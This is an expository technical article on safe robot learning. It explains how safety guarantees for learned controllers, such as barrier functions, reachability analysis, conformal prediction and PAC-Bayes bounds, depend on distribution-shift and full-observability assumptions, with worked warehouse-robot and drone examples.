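# Safe robot learning without a known test distribution or a fully observed state

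## What a safety guarantee for a learned robot controller assumes

A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Data from recorded demonstrations, simulated trials or the robot's own experience shape at least part of a learned controller. Safe robot learning is the branch of robotics that tries to stop such controllers from causing damage or injury. Its strongest results are guarantees, mathematical proofs that a robot will never enter certain dangerous states, or will enter them with at most a small, stated probability.

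Safe robot learning grew out of control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theorists start with a model of how the robot moves and prove properties of that model. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from data by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward and gradually changing its behaviour to get more of it, usually without any proof about the result. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) put both traditions into one notation in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, and pointed out that a safety proof can only come from "the assumptions and structure captured by the problem formalization". Most such proofs rely on two assumptions that can both fail in a real building. They assume that the robot will meet conditions drawn from the same probability distribution as its data, and that the controller has access to every variable on which safety depends.

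### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot drives down a warehouse aisle towards a junction. Tall shelves stand at each corner, and people sometimes step out from behind them. The designers set one rule, that the robot must stay at least half a metre from everyone while it is moving.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the robot's position, speed and load, and the position and velocity of each person near the junction, including anyone behind a shelf. An *action* is a command to accelerate, brake or steer. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action, here a neural network. A *disturbance* is any influence on the next state that the robot does not choose, such as a person's next step or a patch of dust under a wheel. An *observation* is the data from the camera and laser scanner, which excludes the people behind the shelves.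 The *safety constraint* is the half-metre rule, written as an inequality.

In the notation of Brunke and colleagues, one time step reads

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $w_k$ the disturbance and $f_k$ the dynamics, the law that produces the next state. The constraint is $c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0$. At the junction, $c$ is half a metre minus the distance to the nearest person, and it applies whenever the robot moves.

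Reinforcement learning usually models the control problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The policy has direct access to the state. A constrained MDP adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each.

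A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations to an MDP, with a probability for each observation given the hidden state. The policy receives only the observations, so it often needs memory, such as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given all past observations and actions. The junction is a POMDP, but applying most of the guarantees in the 2021 survey would mean treating it as an MDP.

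### Three kinds of promise

The weakest guarantee limits an expected cost. For example, the cost could be the number of seconds the robot spends moving within half a metre of a person, with the expected total capped at 0.1 per crossing. A policy that intrudes for one second in one crossing out of ten meets this cap, and so does one that intrudes for a tenth of a second every time. Brunke and colleagues put such limits at Safety Level I, "constraint satisfaction encouraged", together with methods that only add a penalty for violations to the objective. Expected-cost limits are also the most common kind of guarantee. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe constrained MDPs as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning and assume expected-cost limits for most of their survey.

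A stronger guarantee limits the probability of any violation during a run. Kushwaha and colleagues show how to approximate this in a constrained MDP by setting the cost to 1 when the robot enters a failure state and to 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then essentially the discounted probability of failure. Discounting gives later failures less weight, even though they are no less harmful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts as roughly 0.37 of a collision.

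Safety Level II in the 2021 survey is also probabilistic, but its formula applies to each constraint at each time step:

$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j.$$

A safety probability means little unless one knows whether it applies to a single step or a whole run, because the two can differ greatly. A ten-second crossing with ten decisions a second has 100 steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and violations at different steps are independent, about 63% of crossings will contain at least one violation. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of violation per crossing without assuming independence, designers can add up the violation probabilities of the steps, which requires each step to be safe with probability 0.9999.

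Safety Level III requires the constraint to hold at all times. In its robust form, the constraint must hold for every disturbance in an allowed set, however unlikely. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real constraints need this level. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and a good average over many glasses would still allow some to break. This level requires someone to specify which disturbances are allowed.

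### How a safety filter works

Proving any of this for a large neural network is hard, so many designs leave the network as it is and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects it when necessary. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter as having a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it does not. The robot stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a state from which the fallback works and the filter rejects every action after which the fallback would no longer work.

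A shield uses a discrete model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the standard form, which lists the states, the actions, the possible transitions, and labels for the simple facts that hold in each state. For the junction, an engineer could divide the floor into cells and the speed into a few bands.

The computation then works backwards from failure. It first marks every state that breaks the half-metre rule as lost. Next it marks as lost any state in which every available action could lead to a lost state under some permitted movement of the people, and it repeats this step until it finds no new lost states. In every remaining state, the robot has at least one action that avoids the lost states for all permitted movements, and the shield blocks every action that could lead to one. The proof covers the model, with its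 cells and bands. It applies to the real floor only if the model includes every transition that can happen there.

**Control barrier functions.** These work with continuous quantities. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. The simplest case at the junction is a robot driving straight towards a person who stands still. Let $d$ be the gap beyond the half metre, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest braking. An emergency stop takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so

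$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is the room left over after such a stop. In its simplest version the barrier condition is $\dot h \ge -h$: the closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. With acceleration $a$, the rate of change is $\dot h = -v - va/b$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

When $b = 1$ m/s² and $v = 1.5$ m/s, the maximum allowed acceleration at a gap of 3 metres is +0.25 m/s², so the policy may still speed up a little. At 2 metres the maximum is about −0.42 m/s², so the robot must brake. At 1.125 metres $h$ is zero and only full braking is allowed. In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action within these limits that is closest to the one the policy proposed.

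**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.** This method asks how close to failure the robot will come if it acts as well as it possibly can. Let $l(x)$ measure the distance to failure, negative once the robot has failed. The value function is

$$V(x) = \sup_{\mathbf{u}} \min_{\tau \ge 0} l(\mathbf{x}(\tau)),$$

the best achievable worst moment over all future control signals $\mathbf{u}$. States with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. For the motionless person, and a robot that can only brake, $V$ is the same $d - v^2/(2b)$ as before.

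Because people move, the calculation becomes a game in which the robot picks controls to maximise $V$ and the disturbance is chosen to minimise it. Suppose a person moves straight at the robot at up to $p$ metres per second. Braking takes $v/b$ seconds, so the gap the robot needs grows to $v^2/(2b) + pv/b$. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 3.4 metres for a walker with $p = 1.5$ and 5.6 metres for a runner with $p = 3$. Allowing for runners forces the robot to move very slowly, but a guarantee that allows only for walkers doesn't cover runners.

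The usual Hamilton–Jacobi filter leaves the policy alone until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the best safe control. Wang and colleagues call this the least restrictive scheme in principle, but note that if a policy keeps steering towards the edge, the robot can chatter between the two controllers. Barrier filters correct the policy's actions more smoothly. Computation is the larger practical obstacle, because exact reachability analysis becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows. For systems with many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend neural approximations, but the safety proof then also depends on how good the approximation is. Brunke and colleagues had earlier warned that an error in a learned barrier derivative can make the filter apply "falsely certified control inputs".

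### The guarantee as a conditional sentence

Written out with its conditions, a probabilistic guarantee looks like this:

> *If* the robot and the people move as the model describes, to within its stated error, *and* the starting conditions and disturbances come from the distribution used in the calculation, *and* the controller receives the true state, *then* the probability of a violation during a run is at most $\delta$.

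A robust guarantee is also conditional, but it assumes a disturbance bound rather than a distribution, and it rules out safety violations entirely rather than limiting their probability to $\delta$. If the bound is wrong, the proof no longer applies. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes robust filter guarantees as conditional on a properly specified disturbance bound.

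The optimisation problem at the centre of the 2021 survey includes both conditions. The distributional condition is that the disturbances and the starting state have fixed distributions, written $w_k \sim \mathcal{W}$ and $x_0 \sim \mathcal{X}_0$. The sensing condition is that the policy $\pi_k$ takes the state itself as its input, written $u_k = \pi_k(x_k)$. Brunke and colleagues say they assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state and "neglect the problem of state estimation".

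The distributional condition matters most when the number $\delta$ comes from data. Conformal prediction, for example, sets an error threshold from held-out cases, and its guarantee applies to new cases of the same kind. *L1-DRAC* (2025), a paper on adaptive control, describes the match between training and test distributions as a central assumption of learning-based methods and lists several ways it can fail: the simulator may differ from the real machine, the robot may start from different positions, or the trained policy may drive the robot into situations that the data-gathering policy never visited. Any such difference is a distribution shift. In the warehouse, one could occur if temporary staff hired in December run where the regular staff walk.

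The sensing condition is easier to miss because the notation doesn't state it. In the barrier example, $d$ is the distance to the nearest person. If that person is hidden from the laser scanner by a shelf, the filter will use the distance to someone farther away and allow the robot to accelerate. The algebra is still correct, but the value of $d$ is too large. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the same criticism of standard barrier filters, which "implicitly assume full perception of the environment".

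When a condition fails, the guarantee remains true as a conditional statement but no longer limits the failure rate. A $\delta$ of 1% is then neither an upper bound nor an estimate, though the robot may still be safe through luck or generous margins. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) lists "false confidence" as the primary risk of its method, because people may trust a probabilistic guarantee when its assumptions don't hold.

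An experiment in the 2021 survey shows how a false assumption can cause a safety violation. Brunke and colleagues simulated a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and gave its controller a model with 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. The controller used this model to predict the drone's motion and choose actions that would respect a position limit. Because the real drone was lighter and easier to turn than the model, the controller's thrust carried it quickly over the limit. A second controller learned a correction from flight data, kept a margin proportional to the 95% confidence interval of its predictions and stayed within the limit. Data can therefore correct a bad model, but the correction is only as good as the match between those flights and the next one, so the distributional assumption is still needed.

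The distributional and sensing conditions can also fail together. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) shows that when some variables go unrecorded, the statistics of the recorded ones can differ between the logs and live operation, so a safety probability computed from the logs can be misleading. Suppose human drivers produced the junction logs and slowed down whenever they heard footsteps. Fast crossings look safe in the logs because people drove fast only when the side aisle was quiet. A robot that copies their speed but has no microphone would also cross fast when someone is approaching, so its fast crossings would be less safe than the drivers' were, even though the warehouse has not changed.

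Individual methods add further conditions. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, one method needs cost functions that are linear in the action, another needs a particular bicycle-like model of the vehicle, and a third needs a smoothness bound on the dynamics and a safe initial policy. Two controllers with the same stated $\delta$ may therefore have very different chances of satisfying the guarantee in a given building.

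### Open in 2021, and since

Brunke and colleagues ended their survey with four open challenges. Two concerned the range of systems the methods could handle and the amount of data and computation they needed. The other two correspond closely to the conditions above. One was "imperfect state measurements". They wrote that most approaches assumed direct access to the state, while real sensors often provide other data, such as images. The other was verifying assumptions. They noted that smoothness constants, disturbance bounds and the assumption of independent, identically distributed samples are hard to check before a robot starts work, and they asked for ways to measure the effect of a wrong assumption.

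In April 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues listed safe learning under partial observability among five open research problems and judged that it "remains largely open". Their example is a car that cannot see around corners. They outline two ways to state the safety requirement. The first is that the constraint must hold for every state consistent with the observations. This would require the junction robot to treat every blind corner as occupied, and they expect it to be overly conservative. The second is that the constraint must hold with high probability given the robot's belief about the state, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as that belief. Their discussion is about a paragraph long and mostly names families of techniques, so it is stronger evidence that no general solution has been accepted than that no existing technique works.

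Distribution shift also remains a problem. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jobs such as grinding and inserting parts, reports that learned policies often "degrade sharply under distribution shifts". It adds that newer models which turn images and written instructions into robot actions typically estimate their own uncertainty poorly, which makes it hard to tell when to switch to a fallback. Manganaris and colleagues likewise treat poor generalisation outside the training distribution as a well-known weakness of learned robot policies.

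According to *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work on robustness to distribution shift mainly measured whether agents kept earning reward, and whether they kept to their safety constraints was "largely unexplored". For the junction robot, that would mean plenty of data on whether parcels still arrive on time in December, but little on how close the robot came to the people it passed.

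## Guarantees computed from sampled conditions

A team can sample the probability distribution of people at a warehouse junction by recording crossings, even though nobody can write that distribution down. Several methods compute a failure probability from such a sample without a model of how people walk. All of them rely on the distributional condition. For now, we assume that the robot sees everyone near the junction, so only that condition can fail.

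### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the early 2000s. The method sets an error threshold that a new case exceeds with at most a chosen probability. Much of the robotics literature uses split conformal prediction, which trains a model on one part of the data and sets the threshold with the other.

Suppose the junction robot has a neural network that forecasts, at the start of each crossing, where every nearby person will be over the next ten seconds. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the team wants to know how much extra distance the robot should keep. It would proceed like this:

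1. Train the network, then freeze it.
2. Record $M$ further crossings that the network has never seen.
3. Give each crossing a score, here the largest distance at any moment between a person's forecast position and their real one.
4. Choose a tolerable failure probability $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take number $k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
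5. From then on, make the robot keep at least $0.5 + q$ metres from every forecast position.

With $M = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.4 metres, the robot keeps 0.9 metres from each forecast position, so the real gap can't fall below 0.5 metres as long as people stay within 0.4 metres of their forecasts. Because each crossing gets one score for its worst moment, the 5% applies to the whole crossing, and there is no need to add up failure probabilities over 100 time steps.

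The proof works by counting ranks. It requires the 99 recorded scores and the score of the next crossing to be *exchangeable*, which means shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes which cards remain. Scores that gradually rise over the year are not exchangeable, because later scores tend to be higher.

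Put the new score among the 99 old ones and sort all 100. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it lands in one of the last five, which has probability 5/100. In general,

$$\Pr(s_{M+1} > q) \le 1 - \frac{k}{M+1} \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality is an equality when scores cannot tie. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proves the case with ties by breaking them at random. A new score that ties with $q$ does not exceed it, so ties can only lower the failure probability.

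The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network. A poor network makes large errors, which produce a large $q$ and a robot that keeps so far from everyone that it hardly moves, but the failure probability is still at most 5%. When exchangeability holds, the bound is also close to the true failure probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) cites a result showing that, if no scores are tied, the failure probability is at most $1/(M+1)$ below $\alpha$. With 99 runs, it is therefore between 4% and 5%.

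The calibration runs must be new to the network, because a network's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on fresh data. Runs set aside for calibration therefore can't be used to train the network, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Barber and colleagues mention an even split between training and calibration as typical.

There is also a minimum number of runs. The rank $k$ cannot be larger than $M$, and rearranging $(M+1)(1-\alpha) \le M$ gives

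$$M \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A 5% level therefore needs at least 19 runs, a 1% level 99, and a 0.1% level 999. With fewer runs, the formula requires a score beyond the largest one recorded. Under Barber and colleagues' definition, the threshold is then infinite, and the robot would have to stay where it is. At the 5% level with exactly 19 runs, $q$ is the largest error in the sample, so a single unusual crossing determines how much distance the robot keeps from everyone.

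### What the 5% averages over

The guarantee averages over everything random in the procedure, including which 99 crossings the team recorded. If those crossings were unusually calm, $q$ will be too small and the robot will fail more often than one time in twenty. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average from one that holds for a particular calibration set. The first does not by itself keep the success rate close to 95% for any one set.

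In split conformal prediction, the long-run success rate varies from one calibration set to another. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that this rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. This implies that roughly 44% of calibration sets leave the robot with a true failure probability above 5%, and about one in twenty leaves it above 9%.

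A team that wants assurance about the threshold it computes from its own 99 crossings can set that threshold at a higher score. Using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th lowers the chance that the true failure probability exceeds 5% to about 4%. However, the robot must then keep a wider margin around every person for as long as it uses that threshold.

The guarantee also averages over future crossings. Suppose one crossing in five takes place during the shift change, when the aisles are crowded, and the forecasts exceed the threshold in 21% of those crossings and in 1% of all others. The overall rate is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%, which matches the guaranteed rate, but anyone who walks through the junction only at shift change faces a rate of 21%. A single blind corner in a building with many junctions could have an equally high rate without changing the overall rate much.

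One remedy is to calibrate each group of conditions separately, an approach called Mondrian conformal prediction. Barber and colleagues describe it as assuming exchangeability only within a group. Every group then needs the minimum number of runs, so a separate 1% guarantee for each hour of the day would take at least 24 × 99 = 2,376 recorded crossings. The team also has to identify the relevant groups in advance.

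If the robot can keep the required distance from the forecasts, it comes within half a metre of someone at a rate of at most $\alpha$. The actual rate may be much lower, because a forecast error above the threshold does not always bring the robot too close to a person. The person may have strayed from the forecast in a direction away from the robot, or the robot may have been farther away than required.

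### Bounding the failure rate of a learned policy

Conformal prediction puts a margin around an already trained model. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) instead used sampled conditions to train the policy and bound its failure rate at the same time. To their knowledge, this was the first attempt at such guarantees for learned robot policies with continuous states and actions, complicated dynamics and rich sensor data such as depth images.

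PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes results that hold with high probability over the training data. The method starts from $N$ environments $E_1, \dots, E_N$, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. An environment is anything external to the robot, such as a layout of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to pick up. Running a policy in an environment gives a cost between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is again the probability of a collision.

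The method learns a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. Before looking at any data, the designers must fix a starting distribution $P_0$, the *prior*. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampled environments,

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}}.$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, which nobody can observe. $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments, which can be measured in a simulator. The square root is an allowance for overfitting. Inside it, $\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $P$ equals the prior and grows as training moves probability to policies that had little under the prior. The logarithm increases with the confidence required of the bound, and the $2N$ in the denominator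 shrinks the allowance as data accumulate.

If 50 candidate policies have equal prior probability and training puts all the probability on one of them, the divergence is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is then about 24 percentage points for 100 environments, 8 for 1,000 and 2.6 for 10,000. Changing $\delta$ has less effect. With 1,000 environments, cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises the allowance only from 8.0 to 9.3 points.

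Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound, so it favours a policy distribution far from the prior only if the training cost is low enough to make up for the distance. The bound needs no held-out data and applies, with confidence $1-\delta$, to the training set used, whereas the basic conformal guarantee averages over possible sets. The bound still averages over environments, so a robot can have a low overall collision rate but usually crash in one type of layout.

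Majumdar and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A simple rule steered it away from whatever its 20-ray depth sensor measured as close, and the 50 candidate policies differed in how strongly they weighted each ray. The published bounds use a slightly tighter form of the inequality, at 99% confidence. The researchers compared these bounds with the true collision rate, which they estimated from 100,000 further environments.

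| Training environments | Guaranteed upper limit on collision rate | Estimated true collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 hardly improved the policy, but mostly improved the guarantee. In a second version of the experiment, which allowed the weights to be adjusted continuously, the robot collided in only about 7.5% of new environments after training on 100. However, its guaranteed limit was 22.4%, worse than the 17.8% for the robot that crashed more often. Choosing the controller with the better bound can therefore mean choosing the one that crashes more.

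A simulated arm with a camera was trained to grasp 2,000 objects, with a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new ones. It then lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the overfitting term lifted about 78%, so in this case the term improved the policy as well as certifying it.

The hardware test used a small drone flying at 2 m/s between large cylinders. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the method guaranteed success in 88.6% of new ones, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result is encouraging but proves little about the bound, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The theorem also covers only new simulated environments, and flying a real drone in real air changes the distribution. Even in the hardware test, the depth readings were simulated. The researchers computed them from a motion-capture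 system that tracked the drone and the obstacles.

### Counting runs without a failure

The simplest calculation of all needs no scores and no prior. Run the finished robot $n$ times and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

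After about $3/p$ runs without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, because a robot with a failure rate of $p$ or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. For a rate of 1%, the exact number is 299 runs. If the plan allows for one failure, the number rises to 473.

This zero-failure rule and conformal prediction give consistent guarantees. Conformal prediction needs only 99 runs for a 1% level, a third of the 299 that the zero-failure rule needs, but that 1% is an average over calibration sets. If the largest of the 99 scores is used as the threshold, the Beta formula gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3%, the same bound that the zero-failure rule gives for 99 runs without a failure.

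For rare and serious failures, the rule requires very large samples. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated the mileage needed to test automated cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

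The rule also assumes that the robot stays the same and that test runs resemble later use. Strictly speaking, a software update in year eleven would reset the count to zero, and no number of miles driven in dry weather would support a claim about driving on ice.

### When the next run comes from a different distribution

To see what a distribution shift does to these numbers, one first needs a measure of its size. The *total variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

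$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common.

Suppose someone is running in 10% of the recorded crossings and 15% of December's, and crossings of each type otherwise look the same as before. Feldman and colleagues prove that when only the mix of types changes, $d$ is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the types' shares. Here both shares change by 0.05, so $d$ is at most (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05.

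The effect on the conformal guarantee follows in a few lines. Fix the 99 recorded crossings, and with them the threshold $q$. "The next score exceeds $q$" is now a single event $A$. By the definition of $d$, its probability under December's distribution is at most its probability under the old distribution plus $d$. That holds for every possible set of 99 crossings, so it holds on average too, and the average under the old distribution is at most $\alpha$. Therefore

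$$\Pr(\text{failure after the shift}) \le \alpha + d.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $d = 0.05$, the limit rises from 5% to 10%. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves the same inequality as a lemma.

The 10% is an upper limit, and the actual error rate can be lower. Suppose the forecasts used to fail in 32% of crossings with a runner and 2% of the others, which makes 5% overall. In December the rate becomes 0.15 × 32% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.5%. The rate gets close to 10% only if the shift is much more harmful. If 5% of crossings are now of a kind that never occurred in the recordings, such as children on scooters, and the forecast fails in every one of them, the rate is 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. If the new 5% are people standing still to check their phones, whose positions the network always gets right, the rate falls to 4.75%. The inequality gives the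 same 10% in all these cases because $d$ measures how far the distribution has moved, not whether the move was for better or worse. Barber and colleagues likewise observe that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether the error rate will rise or fall.

The same shift increases a small failure limit proportionally more. If a team collects 999 runs and sets $\alpha$ to 0.1%, the shift raises its limit to 5.1%, about fifty times as high. More calibration runs allow a smaller $\alpha$ but do not reduce $d$, so at the very low failure rates that safety cases require, the limit soon depends almost entirely on $d$.

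The term $d$ is also hard to estimate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without access to the two probability densities, which are unknown for a warehouse. A team usually has to assume a value instead. Robust conformal prediction builds the assumed value into the threshold from the start, and the method in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes total variation as a special case.

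The event in the proof depends only on the new score, so $d$ can be the distance between the two distributions of *scores*, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of raw data and can be far smaller. For example, different light may make every camera image from December differ from June's, so the distance between the image distributions is close to 1 and a bound based on it is useless. If the forecasting errors are no larger in winter light, the distance between the score distributions may still be close to zero. Barber and colleagues make this point about their own bound, and Feldman and colleagues suggest taking advantage of it by discarding features that shift without affecting safety.

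**A looser published bound.** For the same numbers, the bound that Feldman and colleagues give is about 14.7% rather than 10%. In the notation used here, it is

$$\alpha + \frac{M}{M+1}\,(2d - d^2),$$

which for 99 runs comes to 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.147. (Their theorem limits the success probability, and its inequality sign is printed the wrong way round; their proof establishes the version above.)

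The extra amount comes from a more general theorem by Barber and colleagues, which allows each calibration run to have a different distribution and the runs to depend on one another. Because there may be no common calibration distribution to compare the new run with, their proof compares the whole sequence of runs with the same sequence after the new run and one calibration run are swapped. When only the new run comes from the shifted distribution, the swap changes the distributions at two positions. If the runs are independent, the distance between the two sequences can be as much as $1-(1-d)^2 = 2d - d^2$, which is nearly twice $d$ when $d$ is small. The factor $M/(M+1)$ appears because one of the $M+1$ possible swaps is the new run with itself, which changes nothing.

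Feldman and colleagues assume that the calibration runs are independent draws from a single distribution and that only the new run is shifted. The shorter argument applies to their method under those assumptions, so their limit could also be 10%. The gap between the two limits widens for larger shifts, and at $d = 0.2$ they are 25% and about 41%.

The general theorem is still needed when the calibration data drift. In an experiment on electricity use in Australia, Barber and colleagues found that the success rate of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period. Giving older data less weight kept the rate near the target. Adaptive conformal inference responds to drift by moving the threshold as errors come in.

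**Shifts that the robot causes.** Once the team installs the new margin, the robot keeps a greater distance from people at the junction, and they may learn that it always gives way and start stepping out without looking. The calibration crossings, which the team recorded with the old margin, no longer represent what happens there.

Mahrous and Di Pietro study this kind of loop, in which deploying a predictor changes the data it receives. They assume that the total variation distance between the conditions under two predictors is at most $L$ times the distance between the predictors, so $L$ measures how strongly the conditions depend on the predictor. If the predictor used during calibration is within $\varepsilon$ of the one that repeated retraining converges to, the failure limit for that final predictor is $\alpha + L\varepsilon$, which is the $\alpha + d$ bound with $d = L\varepsilon$.

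Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that, for $L$ below 1, the required sample grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 times the usual amount at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$. At $L = 1$ and above, no procedure with a finite sample can guarantee an informative result in every environment of this kind. They tested the theory on partly synthetic credit-scoring data and controlled simulations, and did not measure $L$ for people around a delivery robot. The practical advice still applies, which is to fix the controller first and then record the calibration runs with that controller in charge.

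### A drone that learns when to raise the alarm

Feldman and colleagues tested several of these points in drone experiments. They had a person watch simulated flights and stop each one when it began to look dangerous, so they did not have to write down what counts as unsafe. They recorded the drone's state at that moment as an error. In later flights, a warning system measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded error and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

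The threshold comes from a variant of conformal prediction that uses the distances among the recorded errors, so the researchers don't need to hold out any data, which matters when failures are scarce. The method guarantees that, on average, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the flights that become unsafe do so without an alarm. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and a system that sounded all the time would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also compared each state with states from safe flights.

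In one simulation, the drone flew towards a goal past pillars that its controller had no information about, and 52% of the demonstration flights crashed. With 25 recorded errors and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee limits crashes without a warning to 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of flights. None of the 50 test flights crashed without a warning. In another simulation, a drone used camera images to steer towards a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The share of missed failures, averaged over 20 random splits of these data, stayed below $\epsilon$ for every image representation the researchers tried.

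They then deliberately changed how often the drone started in the upper or lower half of the room, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. The warning system had 25 recorded errors and a target miss rate of 5%. When all 25 errors came from flights that started in the lower half, the miss rate climbed steeply as upper starts became more common in the test, and the theoretical limit was fairly close to the observed rate. When a quarter or a half of the recorded flights had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tested. The limit was far too pessimistic when a type of failure was under-represented in the recordings rather than missing. For example, with an even split in the recordings and only upper starts in the test, $d$ could be as large as 0.5, and even the tighter $\alpha + d$ limit would be 55%.

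A safety measure can undermine its own calibration by changing how the robot behaves. When Feldman and colleagues used a map of dangerous states to forbid the drone to enter them, the crash rate fell from 52% to 32%, but the remaining crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles, where the map had gaps. Their preferred design keeps the original controller running until its planned path triggers an alarm, then switches to a fallback that steers towards a recorded safe flight. The drone behaves as it did during calibration until the alarm, so the guarantee still applies. This design had a crash rate of 14%.

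The fallback has no guarantee. The researchers describe the overall failure rate as heuristic because it assumes that the fallback nearly always works after the alarm sounds.

For the hardware test, one of them reviewed 100 simulated flights around a table, a ladder and a gate, and rejected 52. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.096 so that the heuristic failure rate would be 5%, and flew a real drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder. But its danger score occasionally crossed the alarm threshold, which had not happened in simulation with the same controller. Feldman and colleagues suggest that differences between the simulator and the real drone may be responsible. Thirty flights are too few to check the 5% figure, because by the zero-failure rule even 30 flights without a failure would only have shown a failure rate below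 about 10%.

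## Evidence from deployments and robustness tests

Automated cars provide the largest public record of learned controllers failing outside the laboratory. In the United States, companies must report many crashes involving these cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates selected accidents. Both agencies' files often record what a vehicle detected, and when, before something went wrong.

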